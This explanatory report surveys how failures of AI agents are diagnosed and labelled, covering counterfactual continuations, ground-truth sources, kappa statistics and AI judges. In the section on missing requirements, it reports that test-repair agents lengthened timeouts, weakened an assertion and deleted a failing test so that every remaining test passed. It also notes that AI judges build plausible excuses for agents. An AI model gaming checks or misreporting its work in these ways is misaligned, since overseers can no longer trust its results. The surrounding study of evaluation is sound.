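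In the study, an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B attempted each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times. It passed 77 tasks every time and never passed 28. The study used failed runs from the 21 tasks the agent passed between two and six times, because these were the only tasks where a failed run could instead have passed. This also excluded tasks that were impossible for the agent, including any that faulty tests had made impossible.

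The researchers returned to a step by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and checking that every output matched. This worked for 70 of the 94 runs, and they discarded the rest. They had the agent continue from each restored point at least eight times, and more often where the value seemed to fall. The final 47 failed runs took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 each.

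Four OpenAI models labelled all 47 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and a person with a software background each labelled 30 of them, without seeing the measurements or the other labels.

| Position of the label | Four OpenAI judges | Claude Opus 5.5 | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decisive drop | 67 | 3 | 3 |
| Within it | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 8 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 7 | 10 |
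| No mistake found | 26 | 11 | 7 |

Many of the early labels marked steps where the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall. Overall, 81% of the four judges' labels were either on such a step or after the decisive drop. The figure was 89% for Claude and 83% for the person. Results were similar for a second agent, running on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, where 76% of the judges' labels across 60 failed runs were in these positions.

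The decisive step often looked harmless. In one task from the plotting library matplotlib, the agent ran a search at step 6 that led it to the wrong part of the code. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from before the search and in none from after it. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit. Judges more often marked the point where the agent stated its wrong idea in full or acted on it.

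The judges were asked to find the earliest mistake, and these labels may be correct answers to that question. An agent can make a real mistake and recover, which may explain some of the mistakes that the two newest OpenAI judges found in 8 of 10 *successful* runs. But labelling a mistake that the agent recovered from doesn't identify what caused a failure.

The judges' labels are also a poor guide to when to restart a run. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting when a fresh attempt was clearly more likely to succeed than continuing would raise success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting where the judges placed their labels would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly by interrupting runs that would have succeeded. In 240 real restarts at the recommended points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, below the predicted 45% but above the 26% expected from continuing.

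The measurements also have limits. Some labelled steps had only 16 continuations on each side, so a small drop could easily be missed. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, and no single step accounted for half the loss. When the researchers simulated their procedure, it found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. The values also apply only to one agent with one step limit, and a stronger agent might recover from the same position.

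### Evidence that an engineer can check

Few teams can run hundreds of continuations for every failure, so engineers will often have to work from a written diagnosis. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) studies such diagnoses at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. Westermo tests its devices automatically every night. After a failure, engineers search the logs of several machines to decide whether the fault is in the product, the test framework or the environment.

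The researchers had GPT-5.4 retrieve the logs and write a report with a probable cause, supporting evidence and next steps. Six employees assessed reports on two real failures. They repeatedly named the evidence section among the most valuable parts because it led them to relevant log entries, even when they rejected the proposed cause. They also asked for the reports to state whether a failure came from the test framework or the device's software.

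A plausible but wrong diagnosis could still mislead an engineer who had put the report aside. One participant said that if the AI called something normal, "you might not even think about looking there." The reports' confidence scores helped little because participants found them hard to interpret. Incorrect times in the evidence section also made some log entries hard to find.

Jansson and colleagues also generated 120 reports to see how often repeated analyses reached the same conclusion. They note that agreement measures consistency, not correctness, since every report can contain the same mistake. The study had no independently confirmed causes and didn't time engineers working without the reports. Its results therefore support showing engineers the relevant logs first, but they don't establish whether the diagnoses were right or saved time.

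## Where ground-truth labels come from, and the cases that resist them

Checking a diagnosis of a failed run requires a correct label to compare it with. The Westermo study had none. Researchers and testing companies get ground-truth labels in four main ways: they plant defects themselves, ask experts, inspect the data a run leaves behind, or wait to see what developers do with the bug report. Each method can produce a wrong label, and some failures have no right label until somebody decides what the product should do.

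### Planting the defects

The surest way to know that a product has a bug is to plant it. Wang and colleagues planted 95 bugs for GUITAR-Bench, and much of their work went into making them resemble natural ones. They collected 3,595 bug fixes from 22 open-source applications and had a language model condense a sample into 26 patterns, such as a button that isn't connected to the code it should run. The model then edited each test application to introduce bugs that fit the patterns. For every bug, it recorded the correct behaviour, the symptom a user would see and the steps to reproduce it.

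The researchers replayed those steps on a clean copy and an altered copy, and kept a defect only if its symptom appeared in the altered copy and not in the clean one. Two people then checked each of the 103 remaining defects by hand. They agreed on 85% of them, and a third person settled the rest. In the end, 95 defects passed.

So the defects are almost certainly present, but they may not represent the bugs that testers meet in practice. Although the mix of categories is close to that of the real fixes, the researchers left out fixes whose cause lay outside the part of the application that draws the screen, and each planted edit is small and confined to one element. Ten of the 20 applications are AI-made imitations of commercial products such as Gmail, and these contain 55 of the 95 defects.

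A planted defect counts as wrong because it behaves differently from the clean copy, which the tester never sees. One planted bug leaves a dialog box open after the user creates an item. An agent noticed this but assumed the designers wanted to let people create several items in a row. The benchmark counts that as a missed bug, although another product might well work that way on purpose. Repairs raise the same problem. A coding agent that had to fix a "Reserve" button that did nothing made it scroll to the list of rooms. The button opens the checkout page in the clean copy, so the repair was counted as a failure, although Wang and colleagues call it arguably valid.

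The applications also contained bugs that nobody had planted, and reports of these count as false alarms. Wang and colleagues audited a sample of unmatched reports from each of five agents and found that between 5% and 55% of each agent's sample described real bugs, with the highest share for the strongest agent.

### Asking experts

Experts can judge natural bugs, but only if they know what the product should do. Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in ARIA, their car infotainment study, were subjective in ambiguous cases because they relied on a single reviewer. Chevrot and colleagues had professional testers write their tests, then ran them by hand to establish the verdicts, though they say they can't guarantee every verdict.

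Adding reviewers helps most when they judge independently. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents can find and fix bugs without a bug report, four authors each reviewed 50 bugs. They judged whether the expected behaviour could be found in the project's own files, which is a good way to separate a bug from a feature request. They could also answer "unsure". Reviewers who rejected a bug or were unsure had to commit to that verdict before reading the reasoning of the AI judges that had selected it.

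After the four read the reasoning, 49 of the 50 bugs received at least three votes to accept. The last received two votes to accept, one to reject and one "unsure". The AI judges may have pointed the four to evidence they had missed, or persuaded them without new evidence, and the final vote doesn't show which.

### Inspecting the stored data

Many benchmarks avoid human judgement by having a script inspect the files, settings or database records at the end of a run. This works best when only one stored result is acceptable. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. One of them, WorkArena, checks fields in a business database, and the audit found no successful runs among its 24 recorded failures. OSWorld checks the state of a whole desktop computer, where different files or settings can satisfy the same instruction. Of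 its 57 recorded failures, 8 (14%) were successful runs.

The samples are small, so this contrast is only suggestive. Even if a tenth of WorkArena's recorded failures were mislabelled, a sample of 24 would contain none of them about 8% of the time.

When a script's verdicts serve as ground truth for another judge, the script's errors can be counted as the judge's. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an AI verifier that explores the computer after a run to see whether the agent completed the task. The verifier passed 28 runs that OSWorld's official script had failed, but the script was wrong about roughly 18 of them.

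Even a correct check of stored data shows only that a run failed, not why.

### Waiting for the developers

A product's developers usually know best what it should do, and their decisions on bug reports are already recorded. But in those decisions, developers judge what is worth fixing as well as what is broken.

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search for bugs in 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025. They then compared the agents' reports with 2,457 bugs that were already present at that date and that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. At most 8.1% of any agent's reports matched a fix. Yet a panel of AI judges, which had to demonstrate each bug by running the code, confirmed about 85% of the reports it examined.

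Part of the gap exists because maintainers can take years to fix a bug. Paina and colleagues estimate that even an agent that reported exactly the bugs due to be fixed within five to ten years would score only 26% to 47%. But they also estimate that more than two thirds of the valid bugs would still be unfixed after a decade. The agents often reported faulty arithmetic and comparisons, while the maintainers more often fixed cases where the software failed to handle inputs it should have handled.

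A fix is therefore fair evidence that a bug was real, but the lack of a fix is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Even when there is a fix, it can be unclear whether the bug was real. When an AI agent and a person separately audited the same 100 reference bugs, the agent rejected 17 and the person rejected 12, but only 6 bugs were rejected by both.

Developers may also not have responded to a bug report yet. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), researchers used AI-written tests that check a general rule against many generated inputs, and reported 180 bugs to the developers of ten programs. The developers confirmed 109, rejected 3 and had not yet ruled on 68. Precision is 61% if those 68 count as false alarms and 97% if they are left out.

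Even a clear rejection may not be final. *Adjudicator* (2025) describes a Firefox bug report that a reviewer closed as invalid. The reporter kept insisting that the bug was real, and developers later reopened the report and fixed the bug. A researcher who collected labels before then would have recorded it as a false alarm.

### How Ranger changed the question

*When a Test Fails* (March 2026) is the testing company Ranger's account of problems with its own product. When a customer's test fails, an agent called Triage decides what happens next. At first, Triage could either report a product bug to the customer or send the test to FixTest, an agent that repairs tests. Ranger scored these decisions by what happened afterwards.

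| Triage's decision | What happened later | Ranger's label | What the label can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a bug | The customer resolved it | Correct | The customer may have changed something other than faulty code |
| Report a bug | The customer cancelled it | False alarm | The problem may be real but unimportant, or lie outside the product |
| Send to FixTest | Someone filed a real bug | Missed bug | It may be a different bug |
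| Send to FixTest | No bug emerged | Correct | Nobody may have noticed the bug |

Customers cancelled more than half of the early reports, and Ranger concluded that the agent was doing worse than chance. But when bugs are rare, reports filed at random would seldom be right. If one failure in ten comes from a product bug, random reports would be right 10% of the time, so an agent whose reports are right 40% of the time is doing far better than chance.

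To find out what was going wrong, Ranger sorted the agent's written explanations by keyword into 14 groups. It then had a language model review thousands of cases in full, comparing the agent's reasoning with the outcome. Many of the supposed false alarms turned out to be real problems. Some were bugs the customer didn't consider important enough to fix. Others came from a wrongly configured test account or an unstable test environment. In these cases the agent had correctly noticed that something was broken, but the scoring counted every cancelled report as the agent's mistake. Ranger doesn't say how many cancelled reports were of each kind.

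The agent could either report a product bug or send the failure to FixTest, and neither choice was right for the account and environment problems. Suppose the product blocks the deletion of an order because the test account lacks permission. This isn't a product bug, because the product is enforcing its rules. FixTest can't fix it either, because it can read and change only the test and can't give the account a new role. Ranger's scoring would still have marked sending the failure to FixTest as correct, provided nobody filed a bug later.

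Ranger replaced the first question with a narrower one, whether FixTest can fix the failure by changing the test. FixTest can do this if, for example, the product has added a step to its sign-up process. If the server keeps returning internal errors, changing the test won't help, and the failure becomes a draft bug. A second agent, BugVerifier, then decides whether the draft describes a product bug, a problem in the customer's environment, or a fault in the test's account or data.

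The new question is easier because it concerns only what a particular repair tool can do, and Triage can often answer it without identifying the cause. The cause still has to be found, but BugVerifier has a suitable label for an account or environment problem.

Ranger then chose 100 past failures as a fixed test set, deliberately including difficult ones because early versions had scored almost perfectly on easy cases and missed the hard ones. The company reports a "400% improvement" in the agent's accuracy and depth, but the definition of a correct answer changed along with the agent. Some decisions that had counted as mistakes, such as reporting an environment problem, became correct under the new labels. The relabelling was reasonable, but it means that scores from before and after can't be compared directly.

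### Fixed reports that weren't about bugs

Ranger assumed that a report was right if the customer resolved it. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) tested a similar assumption in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*. They examined 7,401 reports that the developers of five open-source Java projects had closed as fixed, reading the discussions and, where necessary, the code changes. The work took about 90 working days.

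Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% led to something other than a fix for faulty code: improvements (9.0%), documentation changes (5.1%), new features (3.9%), refactoring (2.8%) and other tasks (13.0%). Across all report types, 42.6% of reports were mislabelled.

Such errors carry over into research, because researchers often treat a source file as defective if a bug report led to a change in it. In the five projects, between 21% and 70% of the files marked this way had never had a bug, and the unweighted average was 39%.

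Herzig and colleagues suspect that the labels are wrong mainly because the person who files a report chooses its type. Users tend to call any unexpected behaviour a bug, and many tracking systems select "bug" by default. The developer who finds the cause could correct the label, but has little reason to once the problem is solved. These developers resolved "bugs" that were something else, and customers at Ranger cancelled reports of real problems, so neither resolving nor cancelling a report is a reliable label.

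The main figures are consistent with the detailed results, but two smaller ones are not. According to the paper, its first two authors gave the same label to 94% of the reports they both examined, but they disagreed on 340 of 3,093, so they agreed on 89%. Only those 3,093 reports could be counted as mislabelled, which limits the mislabelled share to 41.8% of the total, slightly less than the published 42.6%. The second author looked only at reports that the first considered mislabelled, so the study could have missed other errors.

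The choice of rules matters more than these discrepancies. Under the study's rules, a request to bring an existing feature into line with its specification is an improvement, but most testers would call the mismatch a product bug. If all the improvements counted as bugs, the 33.8% would fall to about 25%. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that different rules would change their results.

### Disputes over missing facts

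Even careful labellers disagree about some failures. They may lack a fact about the run or a requirement for the product, or they may have different views of how skilled a user has to be.

One of Ranger's examples is a test that receives a 403 error, the code a web server sends when it refuses a request. The refusal is a product bug if the permission system should have allowed the request. It is an environment fault if nobody gave the test account the right role, or if the server had a temporary problem. Checking the account's role at the time against the rules for that role would normally show which it was. A tester can also repeat the action with an account that certainly has permission. If that account succeeds, the first account's settings are the likely cause.

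The black screen in the ARIA study is harder to label. During one scenario, the whole infotainment system temporarily went black, and the reviewer counted this as one of the five real faults. A car's main display shouldn't go blank while someone is using it, which supports calling this a product bug. But the blackout had nothing to do with the feature being tested, which may work well. The unit was also on a test bench, disconnected from any vehicle, so the set-up could have caused the blackout. A system log could show whether the software crashed or the unit lost power.

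Azevedo and colleagues also gave credit for finding this fault to the single agent they compared with ARIA. Either the screen went black again during the single agent's run, or the agent reported some other problem in the same scenario and the researchers accepted it. Screenshots from the two runs would show which happened.

Even if the software did crash, labellers could disagree about whether to count this scenario as faulty. They could avoid that disagreement by using two labels, "product bug" for the blackout and "no verdict" for the feature that the test never got to check.

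Sometimes the recording leaves out the relevant screen. Suppose a test requires a warning to appear, and no saved screenshot contains one. The product may have failed to show the warning, or it may have shown it between two screenshots. A video or a log of what the product displayed, if one exists, would settle which happened. A rerun shows only what the product does now, which may differ from what it did in the original run.

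*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* labelled 5 of its 150 runs "unclear" because the published evidence wasn't enough to establish the right verdict. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents on websites, lets its AI judge leave the cause of a failure blank when there is too little evidence. Of 1,505 failed runs, 242 (16%) had no assigned cause in the final count, even though a person reviewed the cases that the judge found uncertain.

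Missing facts cause disagreement in other kinds of labelling too. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of how people label abusive comments, cites a study in which most judgements changed once the labellers saw more of the context. Labellers who lack that context have to guess at it, and their guesses differ.

### Disputes over missing requirements

Chevrot and colleagues' agent typed the place name "Rochester" all at once. The site suggests "Rochester (Pennsylvania)" only when someone types the name letter by letter, so the test couldn't continue.

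The researchers classed this as a limitation of the agent, which is reasonable because the field works for anyone who types normally and the human testers had no trouble with it. But the field may also fail for people who paste text, dictate it or let the browser fill it in. A tester could check this in a minute by pasting the name.

If the list doesn't appear for the tester either, the labellers will know how the field behaves but could still disagree, because nobody has said whether it must accept pasted text. This is a product bug if it must, but an agent error if the site's developers promise only to support ordinary typing.

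Ranger's customers have had a similar argument about a test that fails after waiting 60 seconds for the server to respond. Some think the test should wait longer, since the server might have answered eventually. Others think a product that keeps people waiting for a minute is broken. Server logs can show where the time went, but deciding whether the wait was too long requires a written limit, such as two seconds for a search or ten minutes for an annual sales report.

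Waits of this length can be common. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) studied AI agents that write and repair tests for a large business application. Timeouts, including page loads of more than 60 seconds, appeared in 120 of 300 reports.

If there is no limit on response time, whoever handles the failure effectively sets one. A repair agent can lengthen the wait so that the test passes, and the slow response then disappears from the results. Lee found agents taking worse shortcuts. One replaced a check that a value equals 5 with a check that almost any value would pass. Another deleted a test it couldn't repair, and the final report showed that every remaining test had passed.

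*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes a similar problem in a task where people label whether one sentence follows from another. Labellers disagree about ambiguous sentences, but they also disagree about clear ones when the instructions don't cover an unusual case. Clearer instructions can remove the second kind of disagreement. In testing, a written time limit or a list of supported ways to enter text can do the same.

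### Disputes over how skilled the user has to be

Two of ARIA's scenarios involve swiping up on the home screen. The swipe works only if the finger follows a particular path, which the screen doesn't show. On the first attempt, one scenario ended in a bug report and the other in an error. A stronger model performed the gesture successfully in both, and according to the reviewer's labels, the feature works.

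The gesture works, and a driver who has learned it will have no difficulty, which supports calling the first result an agent error. But a driver who has never seen it could struggle just as the agent did, and Azevedo and colleagues describe it as a possible usability problem. The stronger model's success shows that the gesture can be found, but not that most drivers would find it, so it doesn't settle the question.

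The labellers agree on what happened on the screen, but one is thinking of an owner who has read the manual and the other of someone who has just picked up a rental car. If the manufacturer requires that first-time drivers can use the home screen without help, the hidden gesture is a design fault. If it requires only that the gesture works as the manual describes, the agent made the mistake.

A study with real drivers would inform the argument but not settle it. If 70% of first-time drivers found the gesture within a minute, someone would still have to decide whether 70% is enough.

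### Why more evidence settles only missing facts

When two labellers disagree because they are missing a fact, they already agree on how that fact would affect the label. Both accept that the 403 error is a product bug if the account had the right role and the rules for that role allowed the action. Once somebody looks up the role and its rules, one of the labellers has a reason to change their mind.

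The location field and the swipe are like the discount button in the online shop, where labellers could agree on everything that happened and still disagree on the label. A practical way to tell these cases from ones that only lack evidence is to ask each labeller how they would label the run if they had a perfect record of it. If their answers would depend on what the record showed, more evidence is worth collecting. If they would disagree whatever it showed, the question should go to the person responsible for the product.

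Evidence often shows what a product is supposed to do. A tester may find the answer in a design document or in the code, as with the broken check for duplicates in LlamaIndex. In such cases the requirement already existed, and the labellers just hadn't found it. But if nobody has ever decided how long a page may take to load, the product owner has to make a new decision and say whether it applies to runs that have already finished.

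Discussion can also help, but it works differently from evidence. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), a study of how groups make judgements, notes that people with different perspectives may disagree even when the task and its guidelines are clear, and uses discussion as one way to deal with this. Labellers who discuss the swipe may well agree on an answer, but only because some of them have accepted another person's idea of a reasonable driver. An equally careful group could settle on the opposite answer, so the label is useful to others only if the group records which driver it had in mind.

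Finding a missing fact can also reveal that a requirement was never defined. A tester may discover that the account that got the 403 error did have the manager's role, and then find that nobody decided whether managers may delete orders.

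## How far human labellers and automated judges agree

Suppose two labellers sort the same 100 failed runs into agent errors and product bugs, and agree on 90. If each labels 90 runs as agent errors and 10 as product bugs, that is a weak result, because random labelling in those proportions would produce about 82 matches. If each splits the runs evenly, random labelling would produce only about 50 matches, so 90 is a good result.

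*Cohen's kappa* allows for this difference:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 if the labellers agree on every run, and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The probability that both labellers choose a given label by chance is the share of runs one gave that label multiplied by the share the other did. Chance agreement is the sum of these products over all labels.

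| | Product bugs rare | Product bugs common |
|---|---|---|
| Each labeller's totals | 90 agent errors, 10 bugs | 50 agent errors, 50 bugs |
| Both choose agent error | 85 | 45 |
| Both choose product bug | 5 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Chance agreement | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Kappa | (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44 | (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80 |

If one labeller calls a run a product bug, the other has a 50% chance of agreeing when bugs are rare and a 90% chance when they are common. In the rare case, someone who called every run an agent error without opening any recordings would also agree with either labeller on 90 of the runs, but with a kappa of 0.

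### When product bugs are rare

Kappa can be low even when the labellers are accurate, because it depends on the share of failures that are product bugs. Suppose two labellers independently get 95% of the labels right, for agent errors and product bugs alike. They will agree on about 90% of runs whatever that share is, but kappa will be 0.81 if half the failures are product bugs, 0.61 if 10% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. It is therefore risky to compare kappas from sets of failures with different shares of product bugs.

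The fall in kappa still reflects a real problem. If only one failure in a hundred is a product bug, most of a labeller's bug labels are wrong, as with a testing agent's alarms, and the other labeller would confirm fewer than one in five of them. This matters a great deal to a team that files a bug report based on one person's label, but much less to a team that only wants a rough count of agent errors.

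In *LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026), two AI researchers independently labelled 185 runs by agents that operate a desktop computer. They marked five kinds of "control failure", such as stopping without evidence that the task was complete, and labelled all other failures "other". They agreed on 87.6% of runs about whether any of the five control failures was present, with a kappa of 0.75. For the rarer label "other", they agreed on 90.3% of runs, but kappa was 0.47.

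This is because about half the runs contained a control failure, while each researcher used "other" for only about one run in ten. The published percentages imply that one researcher labelled 18 runs "other" and the second labelled 20, but only 10 runs got that label from both.

### AutoTriage: is the agent or the task at fault?

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang (2026) studied failures of coding agents on benchmarks. Their taxonomy separates the agent's limitations from task defects. Task defects include ambiguous specifications, flaky tests (which pass or fail unpredictably) and broken environments, which have no category of their own.

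On one software engineering benchmark, the human labellers reached a kappa of 0.929. Another workshop version of *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa above 0.84 for 158 cases from two benchmarks. These figures don't contradict each other because they come from different sets of cases. The share of task defects also varied significantly between the benchmarks, which alone can change kappa.

Hu and colleagues then built AutoTriage, an AI judge that investigates a failed run and assigns a cause. They tested three models, each with three levels of access:

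- **Text-only:** the judge works from the written record.
- **Read-only agent:** the judge can inspect the environment but not change it.
- **Full sandbox:** the judge can execute code, run the tests and analyse error logs in an isolated copy of the environment.

The best of the nine configurations, GPT-5.2 Codex with the full sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.833 on the software engineering benchmark. A sandbox should especially help with some causes of failure, such as flaky tests, because a judge that reruns the test may see its result change, while the record of one run contains only one result. But how much the sandbox helped depended on the model.

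One version of the paper describes this as 90% of human agreement. That figure is the kappa between the judge and the human labels (0.833) divided by the kappa between the people (0.929), not the share of cases on which the judge and the people agreed. If the mix of labels was similar in both comparisons, the judge disagreed with the human labels more than twice as often as the people disagreed with each other.

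The 0.833 is also uncertain. Even if all 158 cases had come from this benchmark, with the two labels equally common, the margin of error would be about ±0.09. Choosing the best of nine configurations on the same cases also tends to favour one that scored well partly by chance.

### Judges that excuse the agent

Weaker models in the AutoTriage experiment blamed the task too often. Hu and colleagues found that these models constructed "plausible defenses of the agent" instead of identifying the root cause. When an agent overlooks a requirement that a careful engineer would have noticed, a judge can nearly always argue that the wording was ambiguous, an argument that is easy to write and hard to refute.

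This is the reverse of the mistake GUI-Owl made when it blamed its own click for the broken "Clear Completed" button. If developers use such a judge to clean up training data, they will discard some of the agent's real mistakes as faults in the tasks. In a benchmark audit, the same bias would make the tasks look worse than they are. The SWE-Gym audit partly guarded against this by testing alternative fixes.

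Kappa doesn't show in which direction a judge errs, but the LocalLSTC figures do. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the same 185 runs under the same written instructions as the two researchers. It found at least one control failure in 121 runs, compared with 93 and 98 for the researchers. The difference was greater for failed recoveries, where an agent notices a problem but its response doesn't help. The model marked 78 runs, one researcher 52 and the other 34.

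Li and colleagues found that, for this label, the model's kappa was 0.65 with the researcher who marked 52 runs and 0.40 with the one who marked 34. The two researchers' kappa with each other was 0.64. The model therefore matched human agreement only when compared with the first researcher, so a claim that a judge is "near human" can depend on which human supplied the labels.

### AutoJudge: agent errors and environment faults on real phones

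Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of 409 tasks in 104 phone apps, which agents carry out on real devices with live accounts. Outsiders usually can't access the apps' stored data, so a script can't check the result as it would in a desktop benchmark. An agent may also fail because a login has expired, a service is down or a CAPTCHA has appeared.

AutoJudge decides the outcome by majority vote among five AI models that can read images. Each model examines the whole recording, with every action matched to its screenshot, then chooses between a pass, an agent error and an environment fault, and gives a short reason. Environment faults don't count towards the agent's success rate.

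The Alibaba team compared AutoJudge with human labels on 668 runs. After leaving out two runs that the people had marked as unclear, they had these results:

| AutoJudge's label | People chose pass | People chose agent error | People chose environment fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 455 | 17 | 1 |
| Agent error | 15 | 144 | 9 |
| Environment fault | 1 | 5 | 19 |

AutoJudge and the human labellers agreed on 618 of the 666 runs (92.8%, kappa 0.83), but most of that agreement was about which runs had passed. Both labelled 177 runs unsuccessful, and they agreed on the cause of 163 of these. That is also about 92%, but kappa falls to 0.68 because few of the failures were environment faults. Of the 35 runs that at least one side labelled as environment faults, only 19 were given that label by both.

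If AutoJudge had called all 25 runs it labelled environment faults agent errors instead, its agreement with the people would have fallen only from 92.8% to 90.7%, or 604 runs. The overall figure is therefore good evidence that AutoJudge can tell success from failure, but very weak evidence that it can find the cause of a failure. The Alibaba team says the cause is hard to find because an agent's wrong action and a problem in the live environment can look much the same on the screen.

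### When experts overrule the human label

Expert reviewers then examined the cases where AutoJudge and the original human label differed, and supported AutoJudge more often than the human label. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* concludes that 92.8% is a conservative estimate of the judge's accuracy.

That conclusion depends on the 618 runs that the experts didn't review. AutoJudge and the people may have made the same mistake on some of them:

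AutoJudge's accuracy = (618 − shared mistakes + disputes where AutoJudge was right) / 666.

The report doesn't include a count of the experts' decisions. If they sided with AutoJudge in 30 of the 48 disputes, its accuracy would exceed 92.8% only if it and the human labellers were both wrong on fewer than 30 of the runs where they agreed, or about 5% of those runs. Some shared mistakes are likely if both relied on the same recordings. If the experts had checked 60 randomly chosen runs from the agreed set and found no errors, they could have been fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the agreed labels were wrong.

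The report also doesn't state whether the experts knew which label came from AutoJudge or whether they read its reasons. As in SWE-sweep, those reasons could have influenced their decisions.

Even so, the result is a problem for treating a single human label as ground truth. If the experts always chose one of the two labels, they must have rejected the human one in at least 25 of the 48 disputes. Assuming the experts were right, a perfect judge would have agreed with the original labels on at most 96.2% of runs, and a reader would have taken the other runs for the judge's mistakes. Once a judge is about as accurate as the people who check it, comparing it with their labels no longer measures its accuracy.

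This means that a quick label from one person has its own error rate. A better reference would use several independent labels, with experts deciding the disputed runs and checking a random sample of the others. It doesn't mean that the judge should replace people, because people also settled the disputes.

### Why published figures differ

AutoJudge, AutoTriage and the RoadmapBench labellers all have a kappa of about 0.83, but the figures measure different kinds of agreement. AutoJudge's kappa includes agreement on whether a run passed, which is an easier question. AutoTriage's kappa covers only failed runs and measures agreement between an automated judge and people. RoadmapBench's kappa measures agreement between two people on whether the task or the model was at fault. It is based on only 40 runs, so its margin of error is roughly ±0.17.

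The choice of cases can raise or lower agreement. An audit is harder if researchers look for borderline cases, as Wang and colleagues did when they checked their AI judge on pairs of bug reports and defects that almost matched. *VeriLA* (2025) instead removed disputed cases from its training data. Three crowd workers judged whether AI agents had failed at each of 1,975 steps in solving school mathematics problems. Their agreement was only 0.41 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two labellers. The researchers therefore trained an automated verifier on only the 973 steps where all three workers agreed. This gave the verifier cleaner examples but left out the harder cases, which were about half of the steps. If a team tested a judge on such a selection, the score would overstate how well the judge performs in ordinary use.

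More categories give labellers more ways to disagree. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examined 125 failures caused by "skills", reusable instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. An automated tool chose the same broad category as the human audit in 117 cases (93.6%), but the same subcategory in only 111 (88.8%). In most of its errors, the tool confused neighbouring subcategories. For example, if an agent left out a function that the task required only implicitly, the tool might label the failure as a mistake in nearby code.

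The effect is stronger when a run can have several labels. The two LocalLSTC researchers agreed on at least 84.9% of runs for each label, but they chose exactly the same set of labels for only 63.2%.

Labellers also agree more often when they have the same evidence and rules. In GUITestScape, Chen and colleagues gave two experienced testers written criteria for correct behaviour in each application, and the testers applied them consistently, with kappa between 0.90 and 0.95 before any discussion. Two testers who had to infer the requirements would probably agree less.

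Agreement figures also depend on whether researchers measured them before or after the labellers discussed their decisions. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, two people working separately agreed on 93.3% of 60 decisions, and the AI judge agreed with their final consensus on 96.7%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the consensus no longer contains the people's individual slips. If the consensus sided with one person on each of the four decisions they disagreed about, and left their other labels alone, each person differed from it on two decisions on average, the same number as the judge.

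### Agreement through a shared rule

Two labellers can agree perfectly because they follow the same rule, even if another team has good reasons to use a different one. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) gives its AI judge such a rule. Under that rule, if the environment was broken or the grader was wrong, the failure "stays a non-model fault even if the agent also stumbled".

Suppose 100 failed runs include 60 with only an agent error, 20 with only an environment fault and 20 with both. One team follows this rule and blames the environment for the runs with both faults. Another team blames the agent for them, on the grounds that a competent agent would have noticed the problem and reported it. If everyone applies their own team's rule carefully, kappa is 1 within each team. Between the teams, it is only 0.55:

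(0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.55.

The teams all read the runs correctly and differ only in how they reduce two causes to one label. They would agree completely if they could record both. The rule is still useful because it stops a single judge from treating similar runs differently, but a high kappa within one team shows only that its members apply the rule consistently.

Two labellers who have to choose a single faulty step can also disagree without either being wrong. *DoVer*, a paper on a debugging system for teams of AI agents, found that several different corrections could each fix the same failed task.

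### Matching the label without finding the cause

A judge can also match the human labels without diagnosing the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined benchmarks in which a judge reads the record of a failed run and names the step or agent responsible. Finding the cause usually requires comparing steps, such as noticing that an agent's final answer contradicts an earlier search result. Yet on every benchmark it tested, a predictor that made no such comparison matched or beat GPT-4.1.

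Suppose 60% of the labels in a collection of failures name the first step. A program that always chose the first step would be right 60% of the time without reading any of the runs. Correcting for chance would expose this, because a program that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0. But a program that relies on a superficial clue, such as which agent wrote the longest message, can still have a kappa above 0 if the clue happens to correlate with the human labels. Researchers can find such shortcuts by measuring how much better the full judge does than a simple predictor given only the clue.

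The problem is especially clear when a judge only has to decide whether something is faulty. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tested whether AI agents could find defects in the original versions of benchmark tasks. The benchmark authors had acknowledged these defects when they updated the tasks. Counting any claim that a task was faulty as a success overestimated the share of defects found by up to 54 percentage points, compared with requiring the agent to identify the right defect. Under the stricter rule, GPT-5.4 working in Codex found 35% to 60% of the defects, depending on the benchmark.

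An agent that flags a faulty task for the wrong reason doesn't tell the task's developers what to fix, and it may flag a sound task just as readily. For this reason, *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* recommends that automated tools show the exact step, instruction or difference in output behind each label. Two labellers can then compare that evidence to find out whether they agree about the cause or only chose the same label.

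## How labelling disagreement changes reported results

When labellers disagree about failed runs, a published success rate depends partly on whose labels the researchers used. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, the audit of 150 recorded failures, gives an idea of how much, because four labellers judged most of the same runs.

### Four labellers, one set of failures
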